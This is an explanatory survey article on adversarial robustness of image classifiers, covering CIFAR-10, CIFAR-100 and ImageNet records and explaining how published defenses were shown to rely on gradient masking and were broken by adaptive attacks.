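The diffusion model learned from the same 50,000 training images as the classifier, so it supplies plausible variations on those images rather than new photographs. A robust network evidently learns from these variations. Another possible explanation for the improvement is that synthetic images resemble the test images too closely. *Rethinking RobustBench* (2025) raises the question of whether this similarity gives networks an implicit information advantage. Direct leakage from the test set is unlikely in the case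 of Wang and colleagues, who used no outside data for CIFAR-10 and measured FID against the training images. Their method also improved results on CIFAR-100 and on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers.

Bartoldson and colleagues kept most of this recipe but used six times as many synthetic images, lowered the images' FID to 1.65, and trained a somewhat larger network for much longer. They chose the proportions using scaling laws that predict robustness from model size, data and computation. Their robust accuracy was three points higher than that of Wang and colleagues. By comparison, Peng and colleagues' new architecture had gained 0.38 points.

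### Scores missing from the leaderboard

The leaderboard has been flat since 2024 partly because it is missing newer results. No CIFAR-10 entry in the April 2026 version is dated later than 2024, and Bunzel also found none from 2025 or 2026. Researchers may have stopped submitting models, or the maintainers may have stopped adding them. At least one higher score exists outside the leaderboard.

*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reported a vision transformer with a robust accuracy of 74.97% under AutoAttack, 1.26 points above the leaderboard's best. Its clean accuracy was 95.76%, about two points higher than that of Bartoldson and colleagues' model. Nearly every earlier record holder was a wide ResNet, which processes an image by combining information from small neighbourhoods of pixels. A vision transformer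 divides the image into patches and can relate any patch to any other from the first layer. Vision transformers usually need far more training data, and earlier attempts to make one robust on CIFAR-10 had fallen short.

Wu, Song and colleagues used the 50 million synthetic images that Wang and colleagues had made. The table separates the effects of architecture, size and training length.

| Network | Weights | Passes | Robust accuracy |
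|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet of Wang and colleagues | 267 million | 2,000 | 70.69% |
| Smaller vision transformer | 85 million | 2,000 | 71.31% |
| Smaller vision transformer | 85 million | 6,000 | 72.52% |
| Larger vision transformer | 302 million | 2,000 | 72.17% |
| Larger vision transformer | 302 million | 10,000 | 74.97% |

At equal training length, the smaller transformer beat the wide ResNet by 0.6 points with a third of the weights. Most of the remaining gain came from longer training. The transformers also needed a different optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights, but using it on a wide ResNet raised the score by only 0.11 points, so the optimiser alone does not explain the difference.

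This result depended on synthetic data. In shorter training runs by Wu, Song and colleagues, the smaller transformer's accuracy under PGD was 56.9% with CIFAR-10's own images and 73.8% when nine in ten training images were synthetic. Training on synthetic images alone gave 73.6%, so including real photographs in the classifier's training set made almost no difference, though the diffusion model still had to be trained on them.

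*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes a new final stage for networks that are already robust. The stage assigns an image to the class whose typical features lie nearest, and it needs only brief fine-tuning. The paper reports gains on several leading models. Ordinary gradient attacks fail on the new stage because its output can change abruptly with a small change in the image, so the paper had to use a specially designed test. This makes its scores harder to compare with the record series than those of the transformers.

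### CIFAR-100

CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes, so each class has 500 images. The best score on RobustBench from 2019 is 28.42%. Gowal and colleagues raised it to 36.88% in 2020 with extra photographs, and Wang and colleagues reached 42.67% in 2023 with synthetic images. A later attack lowered that figure to 42.66%, which is still the leaderboard's best. Wu, Song and colleagues reached 44.07% with their larger transformer, but the leaderboard doesn't list that result.

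The same additions helped on both datasets, but attacks reduce the accuracy of robust networks much more on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-100 network classifies 75.22% of unaltered images correctly, and an attack lowers its accuracy by more than 32 points, compared with about 23 for their CIFAR-10 network.

The lack of progress on CIFAR-100 after 2023 is weaker evidence of a limit than it seems. Wu, Song and colleagues point out that Bartoldson and colleagues ran their experiments only on CIFAR-10. Part of the stall may be because nobody has submitted a CIFAR-100 network to the leaderboard that was trained with Bartoldson and colleagues' larger and better set of synthetic images.

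### ImageNet and web-scale training

On ImageNet, the largest jump came from training on over a billion images. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reported a robust accuracy of 71.0% with a method called AdvXL, up from the previous best of 59.6%. The perturbation allowed on ImageNet is half the size of that allowed on CIFAR-10, so scores on the two tests aren't directly comparable.

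Most of the training images came from DataComp-1B, a collection of about 1.3 billion web pictures with captions but no class labels, so AdvXL uses the captions instead. A text encoder already trained to match captions with pictures turns each caption into a list of numbers. The image network learns to produce a similar list for the matching picture and different lists for the other pictures in the batch. The attack alters each picture to make this matching fail, and the network trains on the altered pictures.

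Adversarial training on this scale would normally take too much computation, so Wang, Li and colleagues split it into two stages. In the first, the network trained on 5.12 billion samples shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, with a weak attack of one or two steps. In the second, it trained on about 45 million samples at 224 pixels or more, with three-step PGD. They estimate that using full-size images and strong attacks throughout would have taken about 20 times as much computation. Even with these savings, the record model took about 15 times the computation of the previous best.

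The short second stage makes the low-compute first stage usable. In a trial on ordinary ImageNet data, a network trained only on shrunken images with one-step attacks had a robust accuracy of 39.3%. Twenty further passes with full-size images and three-step attacks raised it to 52.5%. Using three-step attacks from the start gave the same accuracy but took twice the computation.

The next table shows how robust accuracy under 20-step PGD changed with network size, the training images and the number of samples in the first stage.

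| Vision transformer | Training images | First-stage samples | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | ImageNet | 256 million | 53.0% |
| Large | ImageNet | 256 million | 55.0% |
| Huge | ImageNet | 256 million | 54.8% |
| Large | ImageNet plus a 13-million-image superset | 256 million | 56.1% |
| Large | ImageNet plus a 13-million-image superset | 789 million | 58.3% |
| Huge | ImageNet plus a 13-million-image superset | 789 million | 60.5% |
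| Large | ImageNet plus 400 million web images | 2.56 billion | 62.2% |
| Huge | ImageNet plus DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 68.2% |

As on CIFAR-10, a larger network helped only with more data. The huge transformer was no better than the large one with ImageNet alone, but it was 2.2 points better with the 13-million-image set. More varied images also helped by themselves, since switching to that set without extra training added 1.1 points. The last rows change several things at once, so they don't show how much each contributed to the final jump.

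AdvXL also improved robustness to attacks its training did not include. Its robust accuracy under an ℓ2 limit was 70.4%, compared with 56.2% for the best earlier model trained against the same ℓ∞ attack.

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, used synthetic images and larger models to reach 71.54% robust accuracy on ImageNet, half a point above AdvXL. They had to deal with a loss that swung up and down during training and led to overfitting.

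RobustBench does not include these ImageNet results either. By Bunzel's figures, the highest clean accuracy among RobustBench's ImageNet models is 81.5%, so the AdvXL record model, with 83.9%, cannot be listed there.

### Is "plateau" the right word?

"Plateau" describes the period since 2024 better than the whole record. The network of Mądry and colleagues misclassified 55.96% of CIFAR-10 test images under attack, and that of Bartoldson and colleagues misclassified 26.29%, so the error rate fell by more than half. Both figures include images that the networks misclassified even without an attack. The share of images misclassified only under attack also fell by a little more than half, from 43.1% to 20.0%.

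The slowdown looks milder when measured by the yearly percentage fall in the error rate, which was about 15% up to 2019, 9% from 2019 to 2021 and 8% from 2021 to 2024. Progress on this measure was nearly steady from 2019 to 2024, then slowed sharply. Even with the vision transformer's score included, the error rate fell only from 26.3% to 25.0% between April 2024 and April 2026, or about 2% a year.

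Earlier slow periods have ended abruptly. In October 2020, Gowal and colleagues described the previous two years of progress as slow "despite this flurry of activity". Their paper raised the record by six points, and later work added almost eight more over the next four years. The big gains came when researchers added something new, such as web photographs or diffusion models, and another such addition could restart progress. But the most recent additions have produced smaller gains. A sixfold increase in synthetic images, together with a larger network and longer training, added three points, and the move to transformers added little more than one.

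ImageNet results only partly support the idea that progress continued on datasets other than CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet score jumped 11.4 points in January 2024, three months before the last CIFAR-10 record on the leaderboard, and has risen only half a point since. The jump does show that a record on one dataset can stand for a long time because researchers have not tried more computation and data. Before AdvXL, the leading robust ImageNet networks had about 200 million weights and were trained mainly on ImageNet's own 1.3 million images, while ordinary image models were already learning from hundreds of millions.

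## How did defenses look robust when they were not?

Adversarially trained networks account for most of the record of robust accuracy because most other defenses failed when someone attacked them properly. Their designers had usually run a standard attack, seen it fail and concluded that the network was robust. Often the defense had only disrupted the gradients the attack relied on, without removing the adversarial examples.

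### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, trained two networks of the same design, one after the other. The first learns from ordinary labels. The second learns from the first network's class probabilities, which might rate a handwritten digit 60% likely to be a 7 and 40% likely to be a 1. Both networks train at a high temperature T, a number that divides the class scores z before the network turns them into probabilities:

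pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

After training, the temperature T goes back to 1. Papernot and colleagues expected the softer labels to make the network smoother and less sensitive to small changes in the input. They tested the defense against an attack that alters a few pixels to obtain a chosen wrong label. Distillation cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. It also shrank the gradients by a factor of up to 10³⁰. A follow-up paper, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016), reported that the defense also worked against the fast gradient sign method.

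The tiny gradients were a numerical artifact. Carlini and Wagner (2016) pointed out in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that a network trained at T = 100 learns to make its scores about 100 times larger, which cancels the division by T. The absolute values of the scores for one image added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. If the correct class would normally lead a rival by 10, it now leads by 1,000. With T back at 1, the rival's probability is about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁴³⁴. Standard 32-bit arithmetic can't store positive numbers smaller than about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds both the probability and the gradient to zero. The larger scores don't change the network's decisions, so its adversarial examples stay the same.

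Carlini and Wagner divided the scores by 100 again before computing gradients and slightly changed how the attack picks pixels. The attack then fooled the distilled network on 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 36 pixels on average. The same attack fooled an ordinary network on 86% of images and changed 45 pixels on average, so the distilled network was no harder to fool.

Carlini and Wagner's longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), introduced stronger attacks that succeeded every time on distilled networks for both datasets. It also tested the claim that higher temperatures give more protection. The older attack's success rate did fall rapidly as the temperature rose, but with a new attack the correlation between temperature and the size of the change needed to fool the network was −0.05, practically none. Dividing the scores by the temperature did not make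 the fast gradient sign method work, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

Researchers still run into the same numerical fault. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes it in classifiers trained on voting data and overcomes it with a modified version of AutoAttack's difference of logits ratio.

### Ten detectors

Other researchers tried to detect and reject adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detection methods from seven papers. Six worked much less well than reported, even against an attacker who didn't know about the detector, largely because their designers had tested them on weak attacks. One detector, which monitors the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of examples made with simple methods such as the fast gradient sign. Against a stronger attack, the best version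 that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and rejected 28% of clean images.

An attacker who knows about the detector has to fool both it and the classifier. Carlini and Wagner combined these goals by treating "adversarial" as an extra class that scores highest exactly when the detector raises an alarm. They then ran an ordinary attack aimed at some other class. One detector had caught 98% of adversarial digits from an attacker unaware of it, but the combined attack evaded it every time. The average size of the changes, measured in the ℓ2 norm, rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

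Some detectors relied on a quirk of the test data. One identified adversarial MNIST digits by variation that clean digits almost never show. That variation came from the blank border around the digits, where clean pixels are nearly always zero and attacked pixels often are not. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, the difference disappeared. Another detector flagged images whose inner features looked unlike those of the training images. On CIFAR-10, it rated the adversarial version as more typical than the original 80% of the time.

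The most effective detector ran the classifier 30 times with random parts switched off and flagged images whose predictions varied. Carlini and Wagner's first attack made it look far stronger than it was. The detector caught 60% of the adversarial examples, because the combined score varied too widely in size for the attack to optimise it. Carlini and Wagner then chose several random versions of the network, kept them fixed, and searched for one change to the image that fooled them all. This succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 the changes had to be about five times larger than for an unprotected network, but they were still invisible. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only one of the ten detectors that they had not completely broken.

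### Shattered gradients

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner gave a general account of these failures. They called gradients obfuscated when a defense's design makes gradient masking unavoidable, and found three ways this happens.

A defense shatters gradients when it makes them nonexistent or wrong, usually through a step that has no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slightly different value usually gives the same row, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

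A classifier with three pixels shows why this does not make an image safe. Suppose it rounds each value to the nearest multiple of 16 and then computes

score = first − second + third − 236,

where a positive score means "cat" and a negative one "dog". An image with the values 107, 69 and 203 rounds to 112, 64 and 208, which gives a score of 20. Raising or lowering any value by one level leaves the rounded values unchanged, so every gradient is zero. A PGD attack that starts from this image therefore never moves and reports it as robust.

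Athalye and colleagues get past such a step with backward pass differentiable approximation. The attack computes the output with the real classifier, including the rounding. When it computes the gradient, it replaces the rounding with a smooth function that behaves similarly. The simplest replacement here is a function that returns its input unchanged, which gives gradients of +1, −1 and +1. To lower the score, the attack reduces the first and third values and raises the second. With steps of 2 levels, it proceeds as follows.

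| Steps taken | Pixel values | Rounded values | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 107, 69, 203 | 112, 64, 208 | 20 | cat |
| 1 | 105, 71, 201 | 112, 64, 208 | 20 | cat |
| 2 | 103, 73, 199 | 96, 80, 192 | −28 | dog |

The adversarial example is only 4 levels from the original, half the usual limit of 8. The approximate gradient is wrong at every point, but it gives the right direction over a distance of several levels. The attack must keep the real rounding when it computes the output. When Athalye and colleagues used the smooth version for this step too, their attacks became much weaker or failed.

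For thermometer encoding, the smooth stand-in replaces each sudden jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp. The encoding's designers had reported 50% accuracy under attack for a network without adversarial training, but the new attack reduced it to zero.

### Stochastic gradients

Some defenses make random choices each time they classify an image. Xie and colleagues proposed one for ImageNet that enlarges the image to a random size and pads it with zeros at random positions. Each gradient an attacker computes is correct for one random choice, but a step that helps the attack against that choice may do nothing against the next.

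The defense aims to classify well on average over its random choices, so the attack should lower that average. If t stands for a random transformation and f for the classifier's output, then

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))].

Because the gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients, the attacker can draw several transformations at each step, compute a gradient for each, and move along the mean gradient. Athalye and colleagues call this expectation over transformation.

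Xie and colleagues had tried a version of this attack with a small fixed set of sizes and paddings, and the classifier was still right on 32.8% of the images it had originally classified correctly. They dismissed an attack over a larger set as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried one out by drawing new sizes and paddings during the attack. Accuracy fell to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong all ten times.

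### Vanishing and exploding gradients

Other defenses process an image through a long loop before classifying it. The gradient through such a loop is a product with one factor for each repetition, so it can become too small or too large for an attack to use. If each of 200 repetitions multiplies the gradient by 0.8, it shrinks to about 4 × 10⁻²⁰ of its original size, and if each multiplies it by 1.2, it grows by a factor of about 7 × 10¹⁵.

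Defense-GAN uses a generator G, a network that turns a short list of numbers z into a realistic handwritten digit. To classify an image x, it searches over many steps for the z that makes G(z) most similar to x, then classifies G(z) instead of x. This should discard any adversarial change, since the generator has learned to produce only normal digits.

Athalye and colleagues avoided the loop by searching directly for a z whose image G(z) is close to x but gets the wrong label, a technique known as reparameterisation. A perfect search by the defense would leave such an image unchanged, so the attack's gradient needs to pass through the generator only once. Their search succeeded every time, so adversarial examples exist even among the images the generator can produce. The changes to x were about 1.5 times as large as those needed to fool an unprotected network.

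However, the real Defense-GAN searches imperfectly, and it often replaced these images with others that the classifier labelled correctly. To attack it, Athalye and colleagues had to treat the whole search as if it left the image unchanged, as in the rounding example. This attack succeeded on only 45% of images, and the defense's remaining robustness seems to come from flaws in its search.

### Nine defenses from one conference

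To find out how common the problem was, Athalye and colleagues examined the defenses accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. They attacked all nine that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical guarantee, staying within each defense's stated threat model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks completely defeated six of those and partly defeated the seventh, Defense-GAN. The table compares reported and measured accuracy under attack for several of the nine.

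| Defense | Dataset | Gradient problem | Reported | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations | ImageNet | Shattered and stochastic | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | Vanishing or exploding | 46% | 9% |
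| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | None found | 16% | 15% |
| Adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | None found | 46% | 47% |

The budget was about 8/255 in most rows and half that for cascade adversarial training, while the image transformations were tested under an ℓ2 limit. These transformations include JPEG compression and rebuilding an image from small patches of clean ones. PixelDefend uses a generative model to replace each image with a more probable one nearby. Its designers had considered attacking the whole system but decided against it because of vanishing gradients and the computation required. Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack by approximating the gradient of the replacement step.

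Another of the seven, stochastic activation pruning, randomly switches off parts of the network. Its designers had tested it only with one-step attacks, and an attack that took many steps, averaging ten gradients at each, reduced its accuracy to zero. The seventh was a detector that its designers had offered as a way to study adversarial examples, not as a defense.

Only four of the nine defenses had complete public code, and Carlini and colleagues report that rebuilding the defenses took five times as long as testing them. Nine papers from one conference are a small sample, but reviewers had accepted all of them, and most claimed to have tested against attackers who knew the defense.

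### Why adversarial training survived

The two defenses that held up were both forms of adversarial training, which changes a classifier's weights but not its structure, so it adds no rounding, randomness or inner search to disrupt the gradients. Ordinary attacks find adversarial examples for about half the test images on these networks, and Athalye and colleagues could not find many more with any of their new techniques. They also recommended checks for obfuscated gradients, and noted that Mądry and colleagues had already run all of them.

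Adversarial training gives this protection only if the attack used in training is strong. Training with full-size single steps can mask gradients, as the collapse of one-step training showed. The thermometer network in the table was also trained against a weak attack, which its designers had made for encoded images, so it never learned to resist the changes that a better attack finds. Its robust accuracy of 30% was lower than that of an adversarially trained network without the encoding. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network did not make it more robust either.

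The claims for cascade adversarial training, which makes some of its training examples by attacking an earlier network, held up mainly because they were modest. Its designers had tested it with a strong attack and reported 16% accuracy. The network of Mądry and colleagues was over 70% accurate at the same perturbation budget.

### The warning signs and their limits

Athalye and colleagues listed five results that suggest a defense is hiding its gradients.

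| Warning sign | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones | An iterative attack can keep improving after its first step, so doing worse suggests that it is stuck |
| Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones | A white-box attacker knows everything a black-box attacker knows, and more |
| An attack with no budget limit sometimes fails | It could replace the whole image with one from another class |
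| Random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss | A useful gradient should lead to them faster than chance |
| A larger budget does not raise the success rate | It includes every change that the smaller budget allows |

Several of the broken defenses had shown these signs in their own papers. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training kept 80% accuracy under the white-box attack but only 67% on images made against a different network. An attack that could change the image by any amount fooled even the most vulnerable version of Defense-GAN only 30% of the time. The three-pixel classifier has the fourth sign, since random changes of up to 8 levels turn "cat" into "dog" about 23% of the time, while a gradient attack from the original image never does.

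A related check compares the gradient with random noise. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defenses that compress an image before classifying it. Replacing one compression model's gradient with noise left the results under attack about the same. The real gradient was therefore almost useless to the attack, and the model's apparent robustness came from gradient masking.

Athalye and colleagues warned that their list might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat a clean result as proof. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites eight papers that used the list this way and gives a counterexample. Parametric noise injection adds random noise inside a network during both training and use, and the 2019 paper that introduced it found none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues adversarially trained networks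 with and without the noise on 100 ImageNet classes. Under ten-step PGD with a budget of 4/255, accuracy was 50.94% without noise and 60.60% with it. When the attack averaged gradients over 25 random draws of the noise, accuracy with noise dropped to 44.50%, so the noise had made the network less robust. The same reversal occurred in all 16 variants they tried, including some on a vision transformer.

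A defense with this noise can pass the checklist because the noise weakens gradient attacks without stopping them. Iterative attacks still beat one-step attacks and larger budgets still help, as the checklist expects, even though every attack is too weak. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding averaged gradients to the checks, but say that this may still miss some cases. Carlini and colleagues call their own longer checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient". They expect some useless defenses to pass all of it, and note that the network of Mądry and colleagues does not meet every item.

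Later tools examine the attack more directly. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu, 2021) proposed six automatic indicators of problems in an attack's optimisation. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, plant an adversarial example and check whether the attack can find it. For each test image, they replace only the network's last layer, training the new one to give one label to the image and its close neighbours and another label to at least one image at the edge of the budget. Because an adversarial example now exists, a sound attack should find it nearly every time, and they set the passing score at 95%.

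The attacks originally used to evaluate eleven of thirteen published defenses failed this test. One attack found the planted example only 4% of the time. Its code let some of the network's internal settings change during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed this and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack found every planted example, and the defense's robust accuracy fell from a reported 60.15% to at most 1%.

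The other two attacks passed the test although both were flawed. The first passed because the planted examples were too easy, and random search found more than three quarters of them. The second moved each image away from the label the network predicted instead of the correct label, so it sometimes corrected images the network had already misclassified, which raised the measured accuracy. The test could not reveal this error because the rebuilt classifier labels every clean image correctly.

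## Have defenses stopped being broken since 2018?

Researchers have kept breaking defenses since 2018, although designers now test them much more carefully. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that the share of papers reporting an adaptive attack (one designed for the particular defense) rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They attacked thirteen of these better-tested defenses and got past every one.

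### Thirteen defenses with better tests

Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defenses that had recently been accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences, and that each illustrated a different idea. Twelve protect image classifiers and one protects speech recognition. Because the defenses were chosen for variety, the failure of all thirteen doesn't give the failure rate of published defenses in general. But Tramèr and colleagues reported every defense they had selected, and the designers of twelve replied and confirmed the results. The table shows five of the defenses, all tested on CIFAR-10.

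| Defense | How it works | Budget | Reported accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | Keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero | 8/255 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | Combines networks that each learn a different yes-or-no grouping of the classes | 8/255 | 57% | Under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | Trains several networks to differ in how they rate the wrong classes | 2.55/255 | 48.4% | 0% |
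| Mixup inference | Averages the predictions for blends of the image with other images | 8/255 | About 57% | 43.9% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Uses one detector per class, trained to reject altered images of other classes | 8/255 | 55% | 37% |

Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques for these attacks. The defenses' designers had mostly tested them with the right tools, but stopped the attacks too early, optimized the wrong quantity or overlooked a software bug.

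Ensemble diversity looked robust because the attacks used to test it had not converged. Its designers ran many attacks, but several were close variants of PGD that took only ten steps. Starting from the designers' code, Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, and accuracy fell from 48% to 26%. With 50 steps it fell to 20%, with 250 steps to 10%, and with three attempts per image to 7%. They then switched to an attack that starts from a heavily distorted image, which the network already misclassifies, and moves back towards the original along the decision boundary. This attack reduced accuracy to 5%, and repeating it a few times reduced accuracy to 0%. The original results had included a suspiciously high score of 30.4% for the ensemble at a budget of about 5/255, compared with 27.8% for a leading adversarially trained network, but the paper's main text did not comment on it.

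Verma and Swami, who designed the error-correcting codes defense, checked for obfuscated gradients but misread the result. They took the fall in accuracy as the allowed perturbation grew as evidence that the gradients were sound. However, accuracy was still nearly 40% when each pixel could change by half its full range, which is enough to turn every image into the same grey square and should leave accuracy at 10% at most. Tramèr and colleagues traced the problem to a chain of exponentials and logarithms that made the gradients numerically unstable. They brought accuracy below 20% by removing the unnecessary steps and changing the loss, then below 5% by targeting each of the nine wrong classes in turn, with five attempts at each.

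Asymmetrical adversarial training was the most carefully tested of the thirteen defenses, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to survive. One version has a detector for each class. It picks the class with the highest score and rejects the image if that score is too low. The designers' attack tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose a picture of a cat scores 4 on the cat detector and 3 on the dog detector. A change that adds 2 to both scores raises the attack's objective from 3 to 5, but the answer is still "cat". Tramèr and colleagues instead raised the score of one wrong class relative to its highest rival, and repeated this for each wrong class. Their attack reduced accuracy to 37%, which is lower than ordinary adversarial training achieves.

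Mixup inference blends images at random, so a sound attack has to average out the randomness. Its designers averaged several finished adversarial examples, each from an attack that had mostly failed. Tramèr and colleagues instead computed the gradient through the whole blending process at every step. Their attack reduced accuracy to 43.9%, compared with 42.5% for the same network without blending, so the defense added almost no robustness.

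The k-Winners-Take-All defense was designed to make gradients useless. A tiny change to the image alters which outputs are among the largest, so the loss jumps from one flat stretch to another. To test the defense without gradients, the original paper used adversarial images made against a separately trained copy of the network, which it described as the strongest black-box attack. Such images often fail to transfer because two networks with the same design can learn different internal features. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around each image, which smoothed out the jumps and revealed the overall slope. Their attack showed that adding k-Winners-Take-All to adversarial training had removed nearly all of the protection that adversarial training gives.

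Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no automatic tool can replace an attack designed by hand. They argued that for any given attack, someone can build a defense that stops it without being robust. They also warned against using their attacks as templates, since several of the thirteen defenses had withstood attacks copied from earlier work.

### Re-evaluation with AutoAttack

AutoAttack, which appeared the same year, instead applies one fixed test to every network. When Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published models that don't use randomness, eight lost more than 30 percentage points of robust accuracy. Of the 28 CIFAR-10 models in their main comparison under the ℓ∞ limit, 18 lost less than six points, typically about three, and the other ten lost between 11 and 40.

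Several of the largest losses were in variants of adversarial training. The table compares four of them with the two best-known methods.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Reported robust accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 56.43% | 53.08% |
| Feature scattering | 89.98% | 60.6% | 36.64% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 90.25% | 68.7% | 36.45% |
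| Sensible adversarial learning | 91.51% | 57.23% | 34.22% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.80% | 58.6% | 29.35% |

The last four methods were less robust than that of Mądry and colleagues, although they had seemed to offer both more robustness and higher clean accuracy. Much of this overestimate came from the loss that the attacks maximised. On the adversarial interpolation network, robust accuracy under even the improved version of PGD was 71.40% with the usual cross-entropy loss, but only 37.54% with the difference of logits ratio. Running PGD for longer with the usual loss would not have revealed the problem.

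A fixed test like AutoAttack also misses some weaknesses. Four defenses were tested with both AutoAttack and the handmade attacks of Tramèr and colleagues. On two of them, AutoAttack succeeded only partially, while the handmade attacks broke the defense completely.

### Corrections on the leaderboard

Of the 98 robust CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench, 16 have a best known score below their AutoAttack score because a stronger attack lowered it. Eleven of those are ordinary adversarially trained networks, and their scores fell by at most 0.13 points. The other five add something unusual to the network or combine two networks, and their scores fell by 0.37 to 11.1 points.

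Three of these five entries add a component to a network that is also listed separately on the leaderboard, so readers can compare the two to see what the component contributed.

| Component added | Original network | Original network alone | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | Bartoldson and colleagues | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
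| MeanSparse | Peng and colleagues | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block | Rebuffi and colleagues | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

The components seemed to add between 1.0 and 4.7 points under AutoAttack, but under the strongest known attack, all three networks score lower with the component than without it.

MeanSparse is applied to a network after training. It replaces internal values close to their average with that average, to remove small disturbances. This creates flat regions where the gradient is zero. The attack that corrected MeanSparse's score got past them with backward pass differentiable approximation, the technique that broke thermometer encoding.

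The neural ODE block passes the network's features through a differential equation designed to pull them towards stable points, so that small disturbances should die out. The attack used to correct the defense's score also included adversarial images made against the original network, which avoided the block's gradients.

Repeated runs of Square Attack reduced the robust accuracy of the k-Winners-Take-All entry, a defense by Xiao and colleagues, to 7.40%. RobustBench also lists the 0.16% that Tramèr and colleagues measured, but they attacked a different network with the same defense, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. RobustBench marks AutoAttack's results for this entry and for the neural ODE block as potentially unreliable. It doesn't mark the MeanSparse entries, so the automatic warning misses some overestimates.

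### Purification

A purification defense, such as PixelDefend or Defense-GAN, is meant to remove an attacker's changes from an image before an ordinary network classifies it. The diffusion version adds enough random noise to mask those changes, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise step by step, which should leave an image that looks like the original.

A diffusion purifier is hard to test because it combines stochastic gradients with a long loop of denoising steps. A sound attack has to average over many random draws and run the diffusion model forwards and backwards for each one, which takes a lot of computation. The CIFAR-10 leaderboard lists no diffusion purifiers, so it can't be used to judge whether they are robust.

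An incomplete test overstated the robustness of ME-Net, an earlier purifier that randomly deletes pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. The original evaluation used an approximate gradient but didn't average over the random deletions at each step. Tramèr and colleagues repeated that attack and measured an accuracy of 35%, or 50% when the network also had adversarial training. Averaging 40 gradients at each step reduced these figures to 15% and 32%. Adversarial training alone gives over 40% on the same type of network, so adding purification made the adversarially trained network less robust. The attack used in ME-Net's adversarial training was probably too weak to find the worst images.

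Part of ME-Net's benefit was real, however. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked its classifier without the purification step, they could not reduce accuracy below 10%, even though the network had never trained on adversarial examples. Training on damaged and reconstructed images had apparently made its features slightly more robust.

Croce and Hein tested JEM, a closer relative of diffusion purification. JEM is a classifier that is also a generative model, and before classifying an image it can take random steps that make the image more typical of its training data. Its reported robust accuracy was 19.8% with no steps and 47.6% with ten, which suggested that purification added almost 28 points. Croce and Hein measured 6.36% and 9.92%, a gain of less than four points. They made their adversarial images against the version with no steps and reused them against the version with ten.

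### Defenses broken since 2023

By 2025 researchers had shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses to be ineffective, according to an early version of *AutoAdvExBench* by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025). Recent examples include AI-Guardian, which Carlini broke in 2023 with the help of a language model.

"Ensemble everything everywhere" (2024) proposed a defense that looked more convincing than most. The defense combines predictions from different layers of a network and from versions of the image at several resolutions. The paper reported a high but plausible robust accuracy under AutoAttack. It also showed that large changes designed to fool the network looked meaningful to people, for example by making an image resemble the target class. This property, which adversarially trained networks also have, suggests that an attack is following useful gradients.

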